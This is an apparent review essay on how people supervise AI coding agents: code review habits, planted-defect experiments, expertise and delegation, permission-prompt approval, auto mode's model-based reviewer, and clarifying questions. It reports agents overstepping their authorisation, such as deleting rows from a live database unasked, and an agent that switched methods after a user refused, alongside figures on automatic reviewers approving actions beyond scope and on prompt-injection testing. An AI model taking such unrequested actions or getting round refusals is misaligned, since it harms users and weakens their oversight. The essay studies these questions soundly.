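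Reviewers became more lenient, approving 30.1% of the time in the earlier half and 36.8% in the later half. Both rates are low because many reviews contain comments but no verdict. About 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's first reviews and their last.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, with reviewers putting in less effort after a run of good experiences. They point out that the typical pull request didn't get smaller, and that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back their comments most, which the researchers take as a sign of less careful inspection.

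But the agents may just have improved. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Better code would get more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date, and found that experience mattered more. But the two are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience as time passes.

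I think the study makes it fairly likely that people push back less on finished work as they get used to agents. This is consistent with the rise in interruptions, since people could step in more while the agent works and check less when they review the pull request. Neither dataset can show whether experienced users catch more of the mistakes.

### Does experience make people better supervisors?

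In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting mistakes in a coding agent's work. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with the agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it had a blatant defect, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

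Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Those who reported more experience with agents did no better, but the success rate rose with Python skill. Beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%.

The study had only 36 participants, including six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The correlation with Python skill was 0.34, which is barely statistically significant in a sample of that size, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience with agents. The tasks were also short and artificial, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the stakes felt low. Still, the result counts against the assumption that people who use agents a lot have become good at spotting the agents' mistakes.

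Most participants were trying to supervise. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but many of the checks couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. In about half of the tasks, participants ran a test or inspection that could expose the defect, but in five of those they saw the evidence and didn't realise what it meant.

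People who missed the defect were usually confident anyway, rating their confidence four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they gave a rating. The time they spent was a much better guide to success. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't.

This helps explain why months of using an agent might not make people much better at supervising it. When a user misses a silent defect, the checks pass and the work moves on, just as they would if the agent had made no mistake. In the researchers' earlier interviews, one regular user described checking an AI's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

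The experiment provides some evidence that the same thing happens within an hour or so. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a blatant one, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 cases come from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

People did improve when they found out what they had missed. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often in the second round, but they were better at recognising the defects they came across. Some of the improvement may be due to practice with the format, and at least one participant started to suspect that the questions contained traps.

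## Do people who know the subject better delegate more?

People who know a subject well seem to get more work out of each instruction they give an agent, but they don't leave it to decide what to do. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an expert's typical prompt to Claude Code led to more than twice as many actions as a novice's. Researchers who watch experienced developers at work find that they plan in detail and check nearly everything. These findings are mostly compatible, but the way Anthropic measured expertise makes it hard to judge how much expertise matters.

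Knowing the subject is different from knowing the tool. In Anthropic's examples, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at Rust, while an accountant who has never used Python but can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce is an expert at that task. Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, studied ten senior and ten junior engineers. Only two of the seniors called themselves familiar with agents, compared with four of the juniors. The difference can also matter for supervision. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with planted mistakes, Python skill predicted who fixed the silent defects, but experience with agents did not.

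### How much work each prompt sets off

Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's apparent expertise at that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precise the user's directions were, what the user asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom.

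Each prompt set off about 5 actions and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. The gap appeared in every kind of work and at every level of task value, which Anthropic estimated from what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace.

But experts also tend to bring different work, so Anthropic ran a regression that controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. After these controls, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, 9% per step compounds to about 41% more actions (1.09⁴). The last column of this table applies the adjusted per-step increases to the novice figures.

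| Per prompt | Novice | Expert, as observed | Expert, by the adjusted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 5 | 12 | about 7 |
| Words of output | 600 | 3,200 | about 980 |

So most of the observed gap is associated with what experts work on, when they work and which model they use. The adjusted figures could still understate the effect of expertise. If knowing a subject leads people to take on more valuable tasks, comparing only tasks of equal value removes part of that effect.

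They could also overstate it, because the controls don't include experience with Claude Code. Someone who has run hundreds of sessions may have learned to write prompts that Claude rates as expert, in which case practice with the tool would be mistaken for knowledge of the subject.

### Success and giving up

Experts also got better results, but most of the difference was between novices and everyone else. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit (a saved change to the code) or the user's confirmation. Only 15% of novice sessions met this standard, compared with 28–33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. Counting partial successes too, the rates were 77% for novices and 91–92% for the higher levels. These comparisons account for differences in the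 work and in whether the user had a software job.

The difference was starker when something went wrong. Among sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as errors or repeated attempts, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A session counted as abandoned if it failed without producing any code. Users who can't tell what went wrong can do little more than ask the agent to try again.

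Some of the gap in verified success may come from how success was measured. People who know software are more likely to run tests and commit their work, which leaves the evidence Anthropic looked for. The looser measure, which doesn't depend on that evidence, also shows a gap.

In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations at least partly succeeded 89% of the time, and everyone else 88%. The gap in verified success was five points. Anthropic concludes that understanding the problem matters more than training in coding.

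### Does the measure of expertise build in the answer?

Anthropic inferred expertise partly from how precisely people wrote, and precise instructions let an agent work for longer. Suppose the developer of the online shop types "fix the checkout" on Monday, and on Tuesday writes a paragraph naming the file to change, the rule for expired codes and the test that should pass. The developer knows no more than on Monday, but Tuesday's prompt gets a higher expertise rating and gives the agent enough information to do a dozen things without asking.

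Requests for verification cause a similar problem. Asking Claude to test three unusual cases suggests expertise, and running those tests adds actions. The rating of a person's expertise can also be wrong, for example when a novice pastes in a colleague's specification or an expert types "yes, go ahead".

The finding is still informative, because writing precise instructions is probably one of the main ways knowledge helps. A user can't state the rule for expired codes without knowing it. Anthropic's data are good evidence that agents do more per prompt when the user's messages look expert, but much weaker evidence that people would delegate more if they learned more about the subject.

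A test taken before the session, or a record of past work, would measure what people know separately from how they write. Comparing the same people on tasks inside and outside their field would be even better, because it would hold their experience with the tool roughly constant. Anthropic's sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it allows little comparison of this kind.

Two studies measure experience independently of the prompt, and their results conflict. According to RDEL's summary of Sarkar's first Cursor study, workers with an extra 6.6 years of experience accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate, after accounting for role, sector and seniority. With autocomplete, less experienced workers had accepted more. Plushcap's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary of Cursor's post on the same study, adds that experienced developers wrote more plans before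 coding. Those plans may have led to better code, which would be a good reason to accept more of it.

Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, studied 9,427 pull requests that agents had written on GitHub up to August 2025. They measured how well each developer knew a project by the share of its past pull requests that the developer had written or reviewed. They classed the top fifth as core developers and the rest as peripheral.

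Core developers didn't delegate more to agents than peripheral developers did. The median was two agent-written pull requests per person in both groups, and the mean was lower for core developers (3.7 against 6.1). Tests and documentation made up 43% of what core developers had agents do, while peripheral developers spread their requests evenly across bug fixes, new features, tests and documentation. Core developers also checked the work more, leaving more review comments per pull request (3.6 against 2.0) and merging less often without running any automatic checks (11.2% of the time against 19.1%).

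However, core developers have to maintain the project, which is a reason to be careful no matter how much they know. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure how much work the agent did for each instruction. The results make it harder to say that, in general, people who know more delegate more, though they don't contradict Anthropic's results.

Session data also leave out the tasks people choose to do themselves. Wu and colleagues found that developers decide whether to delegate, and how much autonomy to grant, before the agent starts. Of those surveyed, 59% worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% did so when guiding the agent would take more effort than the task. Both situations should be more common for people who know the subject well. An expert could therefore delegate a smaller share of the work than a novice and still set off more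 agent actions with each prompt.

### Experts who keep control

The strongest evidence of tight control comes from *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025). The researchers watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others, all with at least three years of professional experience. In the title, "vibe" means to trust the agent's code without carefully reviewing it.

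Nine of the 13 developers reviewed every change the agent made. Huang and colleagues describe all nine as working within their expertise, although elsewhere they list one as working outside it. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, set the requirements and let the agent lead the implementation, without necessarily reading the code. But two of them refused to let it install some software packages, and the third used a debugger to work through its faulty code. The last developer also had an unfamiliar task, but he wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the system worked.

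In this small group, people supervised the code more closely when they knew the subject better. That may be because people who understand a change can read it faster and learn more from doing so. But only four or five people were working outside their field, and all of them were explaining their work aloud to a researcher. The survey recruited people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, who were probably keener on agents than most. The models dated from 2025, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that better tools may reduce the need to read every line.

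In an older internal survey, most of Anthropic's staff, who know both the subject and the tool, said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work.

SWE-chat seems to show the same thing on a larger scale. Baumann and colleagues had a language model sort the user in each session into one of four types. Expert nitpickers give precise instructions and corrections while keeping the same goal, vague requesters leave most decisions to the agent, mind changers switch goals partway through, and the rest are classed as "other". Expert nitpickers were the most common type, and they accounted for 36.7% of sessions even among those in which the agent wrote nearly all the code that the user kept.

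This result is weaker evidence about experts than the type's name suggests. Baumann and colleagues included both "deep domain knowledge" and precise correction in the type's definition, so the result can't show whether people with more knowledge correct more. They also told the model that classified the sessions to prefer this type over "other" for anyone who made specific technical demands, even if that person rarely corrected the agent. An expert who had already agreed a detailed plan and then mostly typed short confirmations could be classified as a vague requester. In a test on 100 sessions, the model's choice matched the label human annotators had agreed on 69 times.

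People who know little about a subject vary widely in how much they delegate. Feng, Yun and Wang gave the ten junior engineers an unfamiliar application to debug with Cursor. Some relied heavily on the agent, and one compared coding with agents to "free-falling". Others rejected all its suggestions because they refused to read such large changes. An average for novices can therefore hide both people who delegate far too much and people who hardly delegate at all. The senior engineers described a steadier approach. On familiar work, they started with a plan and delegated small pieces that they could review. On unfamiliar work, they used AI to understand the system or compare designs before writing code. Company rules also limited personal choice, often determining which tools the engineers could use and what data they could share.

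### Keeping the plan and handing over the execution

Anthropic's study also suggests how experts can delegate a lot and stay in control. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the user or Claude had made each one. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, which covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. They made about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

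Huang and colleagues found much the same division. Eleven of their 13 developers were building new features, and all eleven controlled the design, either by writing the plan themselves or by revising the agent's. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six steps at once. The median across the group was 1.8 steps per prompt.

That isn't necessarily more restrictive than Anthropic's 12 actions per expert prompt, because one step can include many actions. If the step is "Add a score field to both data types", the agent might search for the definitions, read three files, edit two and run the tests. A developer can therefore decide every step while still letting the agent take a dozen actions on its own.

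The survey answers fit this too. The developers were happy to delegate work they could specify, but kept work that depended on their own knowledge. Twenty-eight respondents described agents as suitable for following well-defined plans, and two described them as unsuitable. For business logic and work that needs knowledge of the field, two described agents as suitable and fifteen as unsuitable.

This explanation only partly reconciles the findings. The 70% and 20% figures are averages over all users, so they don't show that experts make the planning decisions themselves. Claude took the most actions per turn, about 16, in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and only about eight where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. Some of the experts' long runs may therefore come from people who let Claude do the planning as well as the execution. And the nine developers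 who read every change still supervised the execution by checking the agent's choices after it made them, which a count of actions per prompt doesn't capture.

Still, the division between planning and execution is a rough guide to which questions are worth a user's time. In the shop session, the developer would probably want to make planning decisions such as whether a discount applies before or after shipping. Most users leave execution decisions, such as which test command to run, to the agent. Sending the trial email to customers was also an execution decision, but it was worth asking about because it was irreversible.

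The percentages describe who made the decisions, which isn't always who users wanted to make them. For example, an agent that picks a database without asking has made a planning decision, and the user may never notice there was a choice.

Users seem to pay attention when they see a plan. In SWE-chat, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended just as the agent presented its finished plan, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all actions. This may be partly because a plan awaiting approval is an easy place to stop.

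Reading an agent's plan helps only if the user can tell a good plan from a bad one. *Waypoint* (2026) cites an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which appropriate plans improved the results, but poor plans led to worse results than no plan. The agents also frequently departed from their plans. A novice may approve a bad plan that an expert could catch before the work starts. Asking novices about the result they want, such as what a customer should see after entering an expired code, is probably more useful than asking them about the technical approach.

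## Why do users approve almost every permission prompt?

Users approve almost every permission prompt largely because almost every request is harmless. But many have also stopped reading closely, and in the one large experiment on this, most participants approved even a dangerous command. Users still seem to want a say in the work, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes.

### The approval figures

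In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%. Better models may have made fewer requests worth refusing. Auto mode also became more widely available between the two reports, and people who switched to it stopped answering most prompts. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so some of the increase may come from differences in method.

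Both rates leave out the prompts that users had already turned off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, which is more common among experienced users. At some point, 62% of users have bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). The rules users write themselves are often very broad. As of June 2026, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers almost the same. The share of users with a rule of their own was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

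OpenAI has seen the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python".

### What a high approval rate can mean

A 97% approval rate alone can't show that many users are clicking by reflex, though Anthropic argues that it suggests this. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a user who reads carefully will approve those 97 and a user who never reads will approve all 100, so they differ only on the other three.

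There is good evidence that most requests are harmless, because automatic reviewers, which don't get tired, also approve nearly all of them. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act freely, and needs approval to act outside it. In its Auto-review mode, a second model decides whether to approve. Trębacz and colleagues report that in an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 720 would have needed a person's approval in manual mode. The second model approved 713 of them, or 99%. Claude Code's users approve a slightly smaller share, 97%. The products and users differ, and automatic reviewers miss things, but an attentive reviewer would also approve roughly a share in the high nineties.

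Another possibility is that users don't mind being consulted but find permission prompts a poor way to do it. A prompt usually shows a command, not what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had set the agent to act without asking, in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision, and some involved both. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often prompts mislead people.

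People do better when prompts are few and easy to understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated personal assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. Every prompt described the action in plain language. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny all 18 actions blocked about 60% of those that went beyond the task and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, averaging about eight seconds per decision. They had more reason to stay alert than a developer does, since over a third of the requests went beyond the task and the exercise took only about 11 minutes.

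Yan asked another 35 participants to set standing rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, although they could have turned the questions off. Yet they approved 67% of the excess actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Part of that gap may arise because people who chose "never" for a category weren't asked about it, which left more lenient people answering. Still, people who want to be asked won't necessarily answer carefully.

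### Why the plan rejections matter

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, thirteen times the rate at which they refuse permission prompts. Someone who approved everything by reflex would approve plans too, so the rejections show that many users read the agent's plans and respond to them.

Users can reject a plan because they want to revise it, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that they dislike 39% of the plans. The refusal option in Anthropic's current plan dialogue is "No, keep planning", and it lets the user tell Claude what to change. A user who asks for two revisions and accepts the third version has rejected two plans out of three, despite wanting the work to go ahead.

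A plan also contains more to disagree with than a command does. Suppose users object to each decision 3% of the time, the rate at which they refuse permission prompts. A plan with 16 decisions would then draw at least one objection about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Anthropic's two figures could therefore both occur even if users paid equal attention to plans and commands. Many people who see plans also turned on plan mode themselves, so they probably want to be consulted more than most users do.

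The plan rejections are therefore good evidence against the idea that users want the agent to leave them alone, because users steer the work when a check-in lets them. Whether they read the commands is a separate question, and the most direct way to answer it is to show them one that everyone should refuse.

### The planted command

Anthropic ran this test before it changed Claude Code's default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

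Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often testers and auto mode disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Putting these testers and auto mode together would have caught 943 commands, only six more than auto mode caught alone.

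The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the clearest sign of approval fatigue in the usage research on coding agents, but Anthropic didn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

But fatigue within the session can't be the main reason testers approved the dangerous command, since about 83% did so even when it came early. Some may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work. Others may have read the command without seeing the danger, or seen it and not cared.

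The testers had little reason to care, because they were working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment built for the study, and would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted. People working on their own projects would probably catch more than 13.6%, though nobody has measured how many more. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. It also matters that Anthropic paid for the study and published it a week before making the better-performing option its default.

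Three additions to the design would show why people approved. Asking testers right after an approval what they had allowed would separate those who hadn't read the command from those who had misunderstood it. Showing some of them the same command with a plain description of its effects would show how much of the problem comes from the way the prompt is written. Recording how long each prompt stayed open would identify approvals made too quickly for anyone to have assessed an unfamiliar command, such as those made within half a second.

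### What practitioners say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Eight of the 115 said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so the other 107 answered the questions about prompts.

Of the 107 respondents, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Many people seem to sort requests by how risky they look. 77% check more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to handle dozens of prompts, and it would produce a very high approval rate. But it depends on the user noticing the request that differs from the rest, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do.

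A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee used to worry about permissions, but the agent kept making similar requests, and "after that, I stopped caring." Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of being faster. Deadlines also make users less careful. One interviewee was often in a rush to deliver and approved requests without much thought.

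The respondents still had firm views about particular kinds of access. Almost all (98%) were more willing than usual to grant read-only access, and 82% were more willing to approve requests in an isolated environment. But 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said the same about administrator rights. Some (22%) refused to grant blanket permission because they preferred to be asked each time.

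These are stated preferences, and respondents probably made themselves look more careful than they are. For instance, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about agents. Even so, the admissions of carelessness are hard to dismiss, since respondents had little reason to exaggerate them. They also match Wu and colleagues' survey, in which 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who review the agent's code carefully.

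Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a preference. They warn against building agents that learn from a user's past clicks and approve similar requests on the user's behalf. A user who repeatedly clicked "allow" to get on with the job hasn't necessarily decided to allow similar requests in the future.

Some users may also doubt that refusing does much good. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different method. The agent is supposed to find a permitted alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method avoided what they had objected to. Users can type a correction to a plan, but if they only answer "no" to a command, the agent has to guess which part was unacceptable.

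### Auto mode and the case for it

In auto mode, a second model does most of this reviewing. The mode began as a research preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and became available to all users in July. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and later versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan.

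In this mode, Claude can read files and edit the project without review. For riskier actions, such as most shell commands, the second model checks whether the user's messages authorise the action. If it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Codex's Auto-review works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, low-risk, everyday actions should go through without friction, and higher-risk ones should stop for review. In Trębacz and colleagues' sample, the reviewing model denied seven requests. Codex found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about the other three. The user was therefore interrupted three times instead of a potential 720, in line with OpenAI's overall estimate of about 200 times fewer stops.

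Anthropic argues for changing the default because it says auto mode is safer than permission prompts as people actually use them. Besides the experiment, it cites real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

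These percentages depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged, as well as on how much harm occurred. If there were equal numbers of manual and auto mode sessions, with six serious cases in each mode, but the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode at the time. Since so many people had written broad rules, some of the harmful actions in "manual" sessions may have run without anyone seeing a prompt. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the harm rate across all sessions would be much stronger evidence.

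The day after the announcement, Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI tools, agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But Willison noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Willison worries most about hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to test this, and none of the firm's 720 attacks succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and preferred to run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm if an attack succeeded.

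In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report less favorable results from an independent test of the automatic reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of actions that exceeded what the user was entitled to have the agent do. Most of these actions broke rules that the user's request hadn't mentioned, such as a rule against deleting other people's files. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the request, the reviewers approved 8–26% of those actions.

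The user knows what they meant, including the parts they didn't write down, while the second model has to infer this from the messages. A prompt lets the user apply that knowledge, if they read it. Anthropic acknowledged the tradeoff in March, writing that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. At that stage the second model missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

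### What the new default does to the evidence

The change of default will make approval rates harder to interpret, because the people who still see prompts will no longer be typical users. Suppose 90% of users click through prompts and approve 99% of them, while the other 10% read carefully and approve 80%. If everyone sees the same number of prompts, the overall approval rate is 97%. If nine in ten of the first group then accept auto mode and all the careful readers go back to manual, the approval rate among people still answering prompts drops to 89%. Users would seem more vigilant, even though nobody had changed how they answer prompts.

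Choices users make inside the program have also become harder to interpret. When Claude presents a plan, the option to accept it and start work usually reads "Yes, and use auto mode", and users who want to approve each edit have to pick a different option. Since the summer, some prompts for shell commands have included an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode. As with Cursor's pre-ticked box, a user who chooses one of these options doesn't necessarily want fewer interruptions permanently.

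A few records would still be informative. Users who had already set a different default kept it, and according to Anthropic's September documentation, they are asked once whether they want to change to auto mode. These users know the setting exists and are choosing deliberately, so the share who declined would be worth publishing. The staggered rollout would also allow a fair comparison, since Enterprise customers stayed on manual approval for a while after the August change. If auto mode use jumped in August only among the plans that switched, and among Enterprise customers only when their own default changed, the default would explain the increase better than growing trust would.

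The switch to auto mode affects clarifying questions as well as permission prompts. Auto mode nudges Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask, so a drop in questions after August 2026 wouldn't show that users had grown tired of answering them.

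## Do users want agents to ask clarifying questions?

People seem to like it when an AI system asks a couple of relevant questions before it starts. In an experiment with 180 people, the half who answered two questions first were more satisfied and requested fewer changes, but they also checked the result less and accepted more mistakes. That experiment used a chat assistant, and there is little comparable evidence from people using coding agents. Usage records mostly show how often agents ask, not whether users welcome the questions, and the two main datasets differ on how often that is.

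### How often agents ask

Anthropic sorted 500,000 Claude Code sessions by how complex the user's goal was. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and questions increased faster than interruptions as tasks got harder. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of when it is uncertain, but adds that Claude may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

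Baumann and colleagues found the reverse in SWE-chat, where Claude Code asked a question in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%. They call the low rate of questions surprising given Anthropic's results.

The two studies differ mainly on questions, since their findings on interruptions are roughly the same. Anthropic found that users interrupted 5% to 9% of turns, depending on their experience.

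The studies define a turn differently, but this explains almost none of the gap between their question rates. If 100 SWE-chat turns contain three questions, they would count as 103 turns under Anthropic's rule that a question ends the turn, and the rate would fall only from 3% to 2.9%.

The definition of a question probably matters much more. Baumann and colleagues appear to count a question only when Claude uses a built-in tool that shows the user a question with a list of possible answers. SWE-chat contains 8,601 uses of this tool and about 229,000 prompts, or 3.8 per 100 prompts, close to the reported rate. Anthropic had Claude read the turns and work out why each stopped, so its count probably includes questions in ordinary text. If the agent in the shop session had ended a message with "Should the discount apply before or after shipping?", Anthropic would probably have counted a question,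 but Baumann and colleagues would have seen a finished turn followed by a new prompt.

Plans also make it harder to distinguish agents' questions from users' interruptions. SWE-chat contains about a third as many finished plans as formal questions, and counting each plan as a question would raise its question rate from about 3% to about 4%. Anthropic says that plan mode may have affected its own results. Some interruptions may just be users rejecting a plan, since 14.7% of interrupted turns ended just as the agent presented one. By a rough calculation, this happened with between a third and a half of all finished plans, which is close to the 39% of plans that Claude Code users reject. Without the interruptions that came as a plan was presented, the interruption rate would be about 3.8%, slightly below the adjusted question rate.

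The studies also cover different people, because SWE-chat includes only open-source developers who publish their logs. SWE-chat's figures changed a lot as the collection grew. In the first release, in April 2026, Baumann and colleagues reported questions in 1.4% of turns and pushback after 39%. In that release, agents also asked less when they wrote nearly all the code, but that difference has since disappeared. In the current collection, both rates are fairly stable from January to September, so the changes between releases probably come more from which projects are included than from agents starting to ask more.

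The conflict probably comes mostly from different definitions of a question, though the difference in users may contribute. Researchers could check this by applying Anthropic's method to SWE-chat's transcripts, which are public. Until then, 3% is best read as a minimum for how often Claude asks these developers something.

### Why agents stop and why users interrupt

Anthropic also sampled 500,000 completed turns and had Claude classify why it had stopped in each one. This table lists the five most common reasons, with invented examples from the online shop.

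| Why Claude stopped | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | "Should I store the codes in the settings file or a database?" |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | "What error do you see at checkout?" |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | "Is the discount a percentage or a fixed amount?" |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | "I need the password for the test account." |
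| To get approval before acting | 11% | "Can I delete the old coupon page?" |

Only the first and third groups are mainly about what the user wants, and together they make up just under half of the stops. In the fourth group, the agent can't continue without the user. The second group is mixed, because an agent that can open the checkout page itself doesn't need to ask for the error message.

Users mostly interrupt for other reasons. In the largest group of interruptions (32%), users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 5% they changed the requirements partway through. A good question might have brought out some of the missing context earlier, but it would have helped less with the changed requirements, since users may not have known they would change their minds.

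### Why a low rate doesn't mean that users dislike questions

How many questions an agent asks depends mainly on the agent, not the user. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, while Claude Code's auto mode encourages it to keep working. Users who welcome questions may therefore get no more of them than users who dislike them. The kind of work also matters, since agents in SWE-chat asked more questions when writing code than when explaining or testing it.

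Users' responses to an agent's questions would be more informative. Answering most of them promptly would suggest that users found them worthwhile, while dismissing them, typing "just decide" or abandoning the session would suggest that they didn't. Researchers would still need to separate good questions from bad ones, because a user who ignores a pointless question may still want to be asked useful ones.

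### Is pushback the price of not asking?

If the agent doesn't ask whether the discount applies before or after shipping and guesses wrong, the developer still has to explain the rule once the mistake shows up.

Some of the pushback in SWE-chat probably arises this way, but the 45.7% figure also includes much pushback with other causes. A question could have prevented some of the corrections and perhaps some of the rejections. However, Baumann and colleagues also count changes of mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead", as corrections. A question would rarely prevent a failure report, because the agent often understands the request and still writes faulty code.

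Users pushed back most often on the visual design of web pages and apps, after 74% of prompts in that group. Clarifying questions have limits here too, because people often can't say how a page should look until they see a version they dislike. Showing them a rough draft may work better than asking.

The 45.7% is also approximate. A small language model sorted the messages, and it agreed with human annotators about whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases.

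*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many failures come from not asking. It turned 75 programming tasks into conversations in which a language model played the user. The simulated user, modelled on the "expert nitpickers" in SWE-chat, started with a vague request, inspected the agent's work and revealed further requirements one at a time.

Another model then labelled the causes of 287 failed attempts. About 14% of the labels were for misunderstandings or bad assumptions that the agent could have cleared up by asking. Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third, and a clarifying question would not have helped an agent that already knew a requirement and forgot it.

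These percentages don't apply directly to real pushback, because they cover only failed attempts and the simulated user volunteered information that a real user might have withheld until asked. But they make it unlikely that most pushback comes from the agent failing to ask questions.

### How people react to being asked

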